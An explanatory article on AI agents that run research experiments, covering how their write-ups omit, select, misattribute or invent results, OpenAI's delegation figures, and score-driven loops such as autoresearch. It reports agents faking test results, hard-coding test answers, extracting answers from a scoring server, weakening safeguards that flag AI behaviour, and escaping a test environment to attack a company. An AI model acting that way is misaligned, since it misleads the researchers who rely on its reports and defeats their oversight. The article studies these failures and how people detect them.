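# AI agents that run research experiments: who does what, what their reports leave out, and how people check the conclusions

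## How an automated experiment reaches a researcher

In an automated experiment, an AI agent does the practical work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a series of steps, such as writing a program, running it, reading the output and deciding what to do next. A person gives the agent a question and receives a written report some hours later. Machine-learning research suits this arrangement best because the whole experiment runs on computers, but chemists, biologists and materials scientists also use agents to direct instruments and analyse data. The person who asked the question often reads only the report before adopting a method or publishing a paper based on it.

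### One question, from start to finish

An invented example shows the usual order of events. A researcher who trains small language models wonders whether they would do better at school arithmetic with a new learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. The researcher asks an agent, which writes a plan to train the model six times with the old schedule and six with the new one, then compare the scores on a fixed set of arithmetic problems.

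The agent then writes the code and starts the runs. A run is one execution of an experiment with fixed code, data and settings. The six runs on each side differ only in their seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. The plan has six runs on each side instead of one because changing only the seed shows how much the score varies by chance.

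Each run that finishes writes its score to a result file. Meanwhile, the software around the agent keeps a log, a step-by-step record of what the agent or program did and what came out, including error messages. The artefacts are everything a run leaves behind, namely the code, settings, logs, data and result files. A small program then gathers the result files into a table, and the agent analyses the table and drafts a write-up, which may be anything from a chat message to a full paper.

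The hand-off is the point at which the pipeline passes its results to a person. The reader sees the write-up, while the artefacts usually stay in a folder that the reader could open. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among software developers, who give an agent a task and later treat its report as the main account of what it changed.

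Larger jobs also have internal hand-offs. An agent called an orchestrator divides the work among subagents and reads their reports, much as the researcher will later read the orchestrator's. In a test on two research questions, Kirgis and colleagues found five instances of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The orchestrator caught all five before the final draft, but it had explicit instructions to double-check the subagents' work.

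### Who does which part

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposes a standard list of the tasks in AI research. O\*NET is the US database of occupations. The list divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. Each phase takes an input and passes on an output. The "Run" phase, for instance, might take a benchmark with its supporting code and produce a set of final results.

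| Phase | Work it covers | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The researcher picks the schedule as worth a test |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The agent proposes six runs a side; the researcher may amend this |
| Build | Code and datasets | The agent writes the training program |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware | The agent starts the runs and deals with faults |
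| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | The agent averages and compares the scores |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The agent writes the summary and the message |

People still do most of the first phase, high-level planning. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by Epoch AI's phases. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Researchers delegate the build phase most readily, and their use of agents to monitor runs has grown noticeably.

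Researchers and AI models share the work of design. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they typically bring a specific research question and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. When they are still looking for a direction, they often ask the model to propose one. These findings may not carry over to agents that run experiments, because the study covers chat, and reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages.

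For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers, who all expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, OpenAI reports that its agents' work has grown in every phase, including analysis and communication. A person can therefore make every decision and still base those decisions on an agent's reading of its own runs. Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale of automation marks this change fairly well. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work and a human combines them, so the human still handles the pieces. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

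### What the researcher would conclude at each stage

Suppose the twelve invented runs end as follows. Scores are percentages of arithmetic problems solved.

| Seed | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 61.4 | crashed |
| 5 | crashed | 64.0 (wrong setting: trained twice as long) |
| 6 | crashed | 64.5 (wrong setting: trained twice as long) |

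Someone who opened the artefacts would find that three runs crashed. Two runs with the new schedule used a wrong setting and trained for twice the planned time, so their scores do not belong in the comparison. Of the seven remaining runs, the four with the old schedule average 61.0 and the three with the new one average 63.0. The two-point gain comes entirely from seed 3, since the new schedule also averages 61.0 without that run. It is therefore still unclear whether the new schedule helps, and the sensible next step is to find out what happened with seed 3 and run more seeds.

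The results table already leaves out some information. The program that built it collected only the result files that existed, so the table has nine rows and omits the crashed runs. Its columns give schedule, seed and score, but not training time. A careful reader would question the 67.0. But 64.0 and 64.5 also beat every score of the old schedule, and nothing in the table shows that they came from longer training. This reader would conclude that the new schedule probably helps, by an uncertain amount.

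The agent then writes a summary: "Across nine runs, the new schedule raised mean accuracy from 61.0 to 63.5." The arithmetic is right, but the summary omits the individual scores, which were the only visible sign that one seed was unusual, so the reader believes the 2.5-point gain is dependable. The researcher receives an even shorter message by phone, "New schedule works, +2.5 points. Recommend switching," and switches to the new schedule.

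Each step here was ordinary shortening and required no intent to deceive. Real reports also leave out most of what the agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 working sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

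The two researchers acknowledge that a report as long as its log would be useless, so being brief is not in itself a fault. Their other finding is more worrying. When an agent had followed its plan, its report resembled what it did, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan. In the invented example, the summary would claim six seeds per schedule because the agent had planned to use six. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it cannot establish that the reported results were wrong.

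### Four ways a write-up can mislead

*Omission* means leaving out something the reader needed, such as the three crashes. A reader can't find an omission by checking the sentences in the write-up, because the relevant sentence is missing. The reader has to start from the log, list every run the agent started, and look for each one in the write-up.

*Selective reporting* means giving the favourable runs or measures without saying that others were tried. If the agent had reported only seed 3, 67.0 against 61.2, the gain would have been 5.8 points. Both numbers would have come from correct runs with the correct settings, so tracing them to their source would reveal no error. A count of all the attempts, together with the rule the agent used to choose among them, would expose the selection. Selective reporting is related to omission, but it pushes the result in one direction, whereas forgetting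 to mention a crash may not change the average.

In *misattribution*, the number exists in the files but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, the average of 63.5 includes two scores from double-length training, reported as if they came from the planned setting. Yang and colleagues describe a real case from software, in which an agent pushed a fix and reported the live system "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version without the fix. Misattribution can be checked through provenance, the record of which run, data and code produced a number. Searching the files for the number does not work, because the number is there. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that such a search accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers.

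The same search helps detect *invention*, where no run produced the number. If the agent had made up plausible scores for the three crashed runs, a reader would not find them in the result files. To detect an invented action, the reader needs to check the log instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" but never ran a test program. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through typed commands, found claims of success backed by fake evidence in 26% of failed attempts. That figure excludes successful attempts, so it is not an estimate of how often agents invent things in general.

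These faults can also arise before the agent starts writing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnosed agents on 100 research tasks, lists invented metrics and tables as faults of analysis, and hidden negative results and missing limitations as faults of writing. A reader who only compares the write-up with the results table will catch only the faults introduced after the table was made.

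The best figure for ordinary use comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled 435 reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Their definition is broad enough to include both a miscounted list of files and a repair that didn't work, and the reports covered programming tasks rather than experiments. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes even though the agent had made real edits and the tests had passed. Many of these overstatements were omissions, where the agent reported a test but left out what it did not cover.

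### Why an assistant's report is different

Human research assistants also forget crashed runs and favour the random seed that worked. But a supervisor who gets one result a week from an assistant has time to go through it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, all of which need review, while reviewers may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work by hand. At OpenAI, agents already work about three workdays for every workday a human works.

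Readers also can tell little from a report's prose about whether the work behind it is flawed. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, reports on work that developers later had to correct were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others, far too little for a reader to notice. Showing people the agent's steps helps only partly, at best. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants who read these steps missed small but consequential errors. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and grew more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

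A supervisor can ask a human assistant a month later whether anything about the runs seemed odd, and the assistant may well remember seed 3. An agent asked the same question a month later has to rely on the same files as anyone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says of agents in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Questioning an agent can work well within the original session. The 339 claims of Yang and colleagues come from cases where users objected and agents then conceded, but those users had already noticed something wrong.

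### The case for delegation

Delegating experiments to agents has advantages, including some for reliability. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although its computing power also grew. Debugging seems to have become quicker too. The company reports anecdotally that attendance fell at several teams' office hours for broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Easier runs can also mean better evidence. A researcher doing everything by hand might have trained one model with each schedule, happened on seed 3, and never learned that the gain was a fluke. With an agent, running twenty more seeds takes little beyond computing time.

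The strongest argument is that agents leave fuller records than people, who seldom write down every command they typed or every attempt they abandoned. Chan and colleagues think agents' extensive logs and intermediate outputs make their work more transparent and easier to audit than the equivalent human work. The invented example supports this view, since the artefacts contained everything needed to correct the researcher's conclusion. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent also supplied a single script that reproduced all the results.

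That advantage depends on the records reaching someone who reads them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems for automated research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. A researcher who runs an agent on their own machines usually has the logs, but going through them takes hours, and much of the reason for using an agent was to save that time.

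## OpenAI: what researchers delegate and when they step in

OpenAI published figures on 6 September and 18 November 2026 on how often researchers in its own research organisation have to correct their agents, along with a good deal about what they delegate to them. Outsiders seldom get this information from a working laboratory. The figures come from everyday work on the company's models, where a mistaken result can influence the next expensive training run. They are strong evidence of how much work the agents do, but much weaker evidence that the conclusions people draw from that work are right.

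### How much the agents run

By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent runtime, for every workday of human labour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, that is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, spread over several agents working at once. Before June, the agents' total runtime was lower than total human working time.

This figure measures agent runtime, so an agent that spends six hours chasing the wrong bug adds three quarters of a workday to the count without contributing any research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the figure as "more than three days of research output" for every human day.

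The numbers had grown again by the November report, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | more than $600 | $2,400 |
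| Daily use at the 90th percentile | more than $7,000 | $23,000 |

The two runtime figures may use slightly different denominators, so the growth between them is approximate. The dollar figures value the agents' use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI says these figures rose partly for reasons other than more activity, such as researchers moving to more expensive models and changes in the models and the software around them. In both reports, use at the 90th percentile is roughly ten times the median. Some of that gap may reflect different jobs, because OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

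### What people hand over and what they keep

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing until August, as did technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which are a poor measure of planning. A training program may run to thousands of lines, while a decision such as "drop this method and scale up the other one" takes a few words. An agent could therefore influence a decision greatly while producing few planning tokens, especially if a researcher relied on its analysis to decide. By November, the researchers OpenAI interviewed described a less clear division of labour. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model,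 but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

People still step in regularly on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, meaning a correction or new instruction from a person while the agent was working. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. Kahn treats them as the time the agents took, but the agents could have been much faster.

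The November report focused on tasks that agents finished without intervention. The unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The other 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a person helped, so it is wrong to say that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", as a summary in Udinmwen's (2026) article for the news site TechRadar does.

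A likely reason for the gap is that monitoring is a narrower task. A stalled machine or a sudden jump in the training error leaves a recognisable trace in the log, whereas serving code has to fit into a large existing system and work quickly. For the reliability of experiments, the 79% matters as much as the 25%, because broken serving code tends to fail visibly. If an agent overlooks a fault in a training run, the run may finish normally and its score may go into the results table with the others, as happened with the two double-length runs in the invented example of the learning-rate schedule.

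### What researchers complain about

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep access to the most capable agents. According to The Rundown AI, the headcount question was about three months of access.

In interviews, researchers nonetheless criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning fluent but low-quality machine output. Researchers can hold these criticisms and still find the agents useful, because an agent that writes a usable test program in twenty minutes is worth having even if a person has to correct its interpretation of the results.

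A study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a clearer idea of what needs correcting. It tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR (2025) found that the agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents are long out of date, but the finding still matters for how people count successes, because an automatic test would have passed much of this code even though a colleague would have sent it back.

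Faulty analysis is harder to spot than untidy code. The technology site The Decoder describes a set of case studies in which agents modernised scientific software. One resulting genomics tool, HelixForge, completed its full pipeline 59.6 times faster than the established program in a test on one donor's data. But across the case studies, the agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically correct. A researcher who delegates this work saves coding time but still has to know what a correct answer would look like.

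It is unclear how much time OpenAI's researchers spend on such checks, because the company's figures break effort down by research area and don't separate writing code from reading an agent's code. From January to September, the largest absolute increase was in safety and alignment, where workweeks rose by 77%. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of an incident in July, when its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

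The evidence is better that people spend less time helping each other troubleshoot. Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels declined during 2026, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI system that examined the sessions and judged how the tasks had turned out. For the September charts, the company used only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. It also dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

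Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 sessions as successes, 30 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how the uncertain sessions turned out.

The uncertain sessions are probably not a random sample of the work either. Researchers can usually tell from the log within minutes whether a program runs without crashing, but they may not know whether a training method works until other people have built on it months later. The charts are therefore probably most informative about coding and least informative about scientific conclusions.

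In the invented example, the researcher switched to the new schedule without asking for any correction, so a classifier that looked for a completed request and a satisfied user might well mistakenly record an unaided success. A classifier that opened the result files and checked the training times would do better, but it would be repeating part of the review that the researcher skipped.

When nobody intervenes, the agent may have needed no help, or nobody may have been watching. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak now averages at least four agents running at once, and a person with four sessions open will follow each one less closely. If the classifier caught every error that researchers missed as a result, the success rate would fall, but if it missed some, unaided successes would rise only because people were watching less closely. Researchers also change their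 minds halfway through a task, so an intervention does not always mean that the agent made a mistake.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses AI models for this sort of measurement. Its index of how much research its Claude models lead relies partly on ratings by Claude.

### Why the rising success rate is hard to interpret

The November comparison used an updated method, so its figures are not a continuation of those in the September charts. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due entirely to better models.

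OpenAI's own rates for different kinds of work show how much this could matter. Agents succeed unaided on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If a team gave its agents one monitoring task for every three serving-code tasks, its overall unaided success rate would be 38.5%. If it reversed the proportions, the same agents would have a rate of 65.5%. People who use agents every day presumably learn which tasks are worth handing over, and this would push the rate up.

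The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. As people come to trust an agent, they may give it problems they used to keep for themselves. If the problems within each time band became harder, that would hide some of the agent's improvement.

Delegation habits probably don't explain all of the rise in success rates. Rates generally rose from January to July across several bands of difficulty, and they at least doubled between March and October in both of the bands reported in November. The agents very probably improved, but the reports don't show by how much.

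Even the October rates are too low for researchers to accept results without reading them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal data, a rate that still leaves one failure in five. The length predicted from benchmark scores was 33 times as long. Naam concludes that real research is much messier than the benchmarks. Part of the gap may come from what counts as success, because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher's first request often leaves something out. But an agent that cannot infer the missing details will still need supervision, so Naam's conclusion mostly holds for delegation.

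### Whether more work produces more knowledge

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August. These figures measure activity and don't show how quickly OpenAI is learning about its models.

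OpenAI cautions against this because research has many steps, and a failure at any of them can hold up the rest. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Suppose a project takes ten days, six for coding and running experiments and four for choosing the question and checking the results. If agents cut the six days to one, the whole project takes five, so it is only twice as fast even though the delegated part is six times as fast. The researcher's own part grows from 40% of the time to 80%. To go faster still, the researcher has to shorten those four days, and the easiest way is to check less. That would raise the number of experiments per researcher, but it would also produce more unreviewed conclusions, meaning findings that people act on although nobody has checked them against the artefacts.

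OpenAI also cautions that its supply of computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Activity can also be only loosely tied to research goals. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class work in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so the total hardly changed. Researchers had apparently found other uses for the machines. Those experiments may have been worthwhile, but a count of processors in use doesn't show whether they were the work the team most wanted to do.

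Astra's reinforcement-learning experiments train a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing in these experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Such runs can be valuable even if researchers learn nothing from them about how to build a better model.

A more direct measure is whether the resulting models improve faster. OpenAI's November report includes a capability index alongside its counts of code and experiments. METR (2026) points out that such measures arrive late, since a gain becomes visible only once a model has it, and that researchers must then separate the agents' contribution from those of people and computing power. Individual stories of agents' contributions don't solve the problem, because people mostly report successes. For example, the insights that interviewees credited to Codex come without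 a list of ideas that led nowhere. A better model is also only indirect evidence about any one experiment, since a team can adopt ten findings, two of them false, and still improve its model.

### Errors that surface after acceptance

OpenAI's two reports do not disclose how often an analysis that a researcher accepted later proved wrong, which would be the most useful number for someone reading an agent's write-up. They count sessions, interventions, code and experiments, and these figures do not distinguish a sound conclusion from a mistaken one that nobody has noticed.

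OpenAI has been more open about its mathematics. On 6 October it released a collection of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day and made further fixes later in the month. A public revision history shows which manuscripts were corrected and when. Experiments inside the company have no comparable public record. They are also harder to check, because confirming a training result may require an expensive rerun, while a proof can be verified line by line.

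OpenAI has disclosed faulty agent work mainly as individual incidents. It described six in September, and The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that they included hidden errors and made-up data. In October, OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. These cases show that such failures happen inside the company, but readers can't tell how common they are without a count of the sessions that people checked for them.

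OpenAI could estimate the missing rate from records it already holds. It could randomly sample analyses that researchers accepted several months ago, and ask people who had not worked on them to trace the numbers back through the logs and repeat the important runs. The sample should include plenty of sessions that the classifier marked as unaided successes, because nobody saw a reason to step in during those sessions.

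## Experiment loops judged by a single score

Such an audit would be slow for most research, but a program can check the answers to some questions by recomputing them. A person sets a measure, such as a model's error on a set of texts, and an agent tries one change after another to improve it. This works for "how low can this error go?" but not for "why does the model make these errors?", where someone has to judge the answer.

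### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known loop of this kind is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It lets an agent improve the training of a small language model overnight on a single graphics processor. The agent may edit only train.py, which holds the model and the training procedure. A person writes the agent's instructions in program.md. Nobody changes prepare.py, which contains the data preparation and scoring code.

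Every training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. The score is "validation bits per byte", which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred while the person sleeps.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch*, an online lesson about the project, describes the loop. The agent edits train.py to try an idea, saves the new version with Git (software that stores every version of a program), trains the model and reads the score from the log. If training crashes, the agent may try to fix it, or it records the crash and moves on. The agent records each experiment in a row of a results file. If the score improved, the agent starts its next experiment from the new version. If not, it goes back to the last version it kept.

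In the morning, the person finds a table like this one, which is invented. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update.

| Change tried | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 0.998 | kept |
| Half the batch size | 0.986 | kept |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.991 | discarded |
| Much wider model | none | crashed |
| Different random seed | 0.985 | kept |

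This is the easiest way of handing over an agent's experiment to check. Failures have their own rows, unlike the three crashes in the earlier learning-rate example. Anyone who doubts the 0.985 can train the saved version for five minutes and compare the scores, which would expose an invented result. Each score belongs to one saved version of the code, so it is hard to attribute a score to the wrong version. The reader should also confirm that the scoring file is unchanged, which takes seconds with Git.

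Karpathy let the agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that together these cut the time to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes fixed oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned, such as a group of parameters with no regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values). The agent had selected the changes on a smaller model, so the speedup on the larger one is good evidence for the changes taken together.

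It is less certain that each individual change is a real improvement. A reader in a Hacker News thread posted by simonpure noticed that the last "improvement" in Karpathy's published chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha notes that some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and Karpathy himself said "These things are fragile."

### How luck gets into the score

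Suppose an agent tries a hundred changes and none of them has any effect, so the scores differ only by chance. The tenth run has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the fiftieth has a one-in-fifty chance. Over the hundred runs, these chances add up to about four kept "improvements". The final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, where one standard deviation is the usual size of the chance variation. Every row in the results file is accurate, and rerunning the winning version with the same seed will give nearly the same score. The rerun therefore confirms the score without showing that the changes improved anything.

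Whether this matters depends on how much scores vary by chance. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured that variation in 26 five-minute runs of a version of autoresearch adapted for Apple computers. The standard deviation for an unchanged recipe was 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the model's depth setting improved the score by about nine times that much, and halving the batch size by about three times, so both effects were probably real. An improvement of 0.01 would have been too small to distinguish from chance. Karpathy's much faster processor fits more training into five minutes, and his scores probably vary less, so we can't use the Apple figure to tell which of the 20 improvements were luck.

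The best of several noisy scores usually overstates how good that candidate is, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate the size of the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If half of the variance between the candidates' scores comes from real differences and half from noise, then on average only half of the winner's lead over the average candidate will remain in a fresh test.

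Hu and Tang also ran such loops, in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions four ways in each round and kept the best version if it beat the current one. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the proposals were real improvements. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop judged versions on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better results over whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias from the measured gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

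Researchers can also rerun the winning candidate with new random seeds to check whether its score came from a lucky training run. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), the best of 44 candidates scored 0.602 on a classification task. The researchers ran the same code with five new seeds and reported the average, 0.616, as their headline result, so in this case the original score was not inflated by a lucky run. New seeds don't show whether choosing the best of 44 candidates has fitted the method to one particular set of evaluation data.

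### A visible score and a hidden one

Validation data are the examples used to choose between versions of a method. When an agent keeps whichever version scores best on them, some of the gain may come from peculiarities of those examples. Fitting a method to these peculiarities is called overfitting to a validation score. The usual safeguard is to test the final result on held-out data, which are kept from the agent and used only for this check.

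Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark published in September 2026, shows the difference. Agents spend 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks. They can submit as often as they like and receive a validation score each time. Whenever a submission sets a new best, the benchmark also scores it on a sealed test whose result the agent never sees.

Bespoke Labs plots the two scores against time. The best validation score can only rise or stay level, but the hidden score of the same submissions can fall, and someone who saw only the validation curve would miss the drop. On a task about making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors, Claude Fable 5.1 at one point replaced its best submission with one that scored higher on validation but lower on the hidden test.

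To compare agents, Bespoke Labs averages the hidden score over the whole run, weighted by how long the agent held each score. An agent that holds 0.2 for six hours and 0.5 for the remaining eighteen gets 0.425. Bespoke Labs averages the validation scores the same way. The relative gap is the difference between the two averages divided by the larger one. If the validation average is 0.50 and the hidden average is 0.45, the gap is 10%. Bespoke Labs warns that a gap alone does not prove overfitting, because the hidden examples might be harder.

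Studies differ on how often agents overfit, but their setups differ too. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude agents on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds and found that validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. Their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, whereas Hu and Tang's had between 16 and 256. Their agents also saw only scores. When the researchers let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A person who sets up a loop can therefore do a good deal to limit overfitting by using a large validation set and restricting the agent's access to it.

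Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting without looking at the hidden data. They condensed each winning method into a very short description and gave it to a new agent, which had the training data but neither the original code nor the validation examples. The new agent failed to match the original score at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

An agent can also copy the answers, which is cruder than overfitting. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) used a loop modelled on Karpathy's to write programs that identify Quranic verses in noisy transcripts of recitations. OpenAI's Codex reached an average error of 0.007, against 0.078 for Anthropic's Claude Code. But each Codex program had 19 to 41 verse numbers written into its code, mostly memorised answers to individual test recordings.

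In a second study, the researchers added a held-out test and told the agents about it. They also removed expected answers from the failure reports and kept the runs separate. The memorisation stopped and Codex's tenfold lead disappeared, though its programs were still somewhat better than Claude's at finding and splitting the verses in unseen recordings. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the results can't be attributed to the held-out test alone. The loop was still useful, and its best program now runs in the researchers' product.

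### Nine agents and a leaking test

Anthropic has used score-driven loops for research on AI safety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents research how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The problem models a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The measure was the "performance gap recovered". If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% after training only on the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of those 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

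Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, where a model predicts which of two replies is better. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could invent methods, while the researchers tuned known ones. They could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and see the scores, though not the answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from selecting methods that happened to score well on that test set.

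The agents also gamed the measure in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained with many random seeds, picked the best model and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, agents ran the candidate solutions to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often correct. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

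Wen and colleagues included held-out test data that was harder than the training data or came from another source. This should have exposed shortcuts, but it missed some because some of the patterns that agents exploited in mathematics and programming also held in the test data.

The best evidence that the agents' findings were real comes from tests on other tasks. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The top-scoring method worked on both tasks, and the other worked only on mathematics. A third test used Anthropic's production training system and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. In that test, a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they did not get a strong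 enough signal from the larger model, so a better implementation might still work.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A later Anthropic project guarded more carefully against these problems. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
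- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards
- obedience to instructions hidden in documents or tool output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

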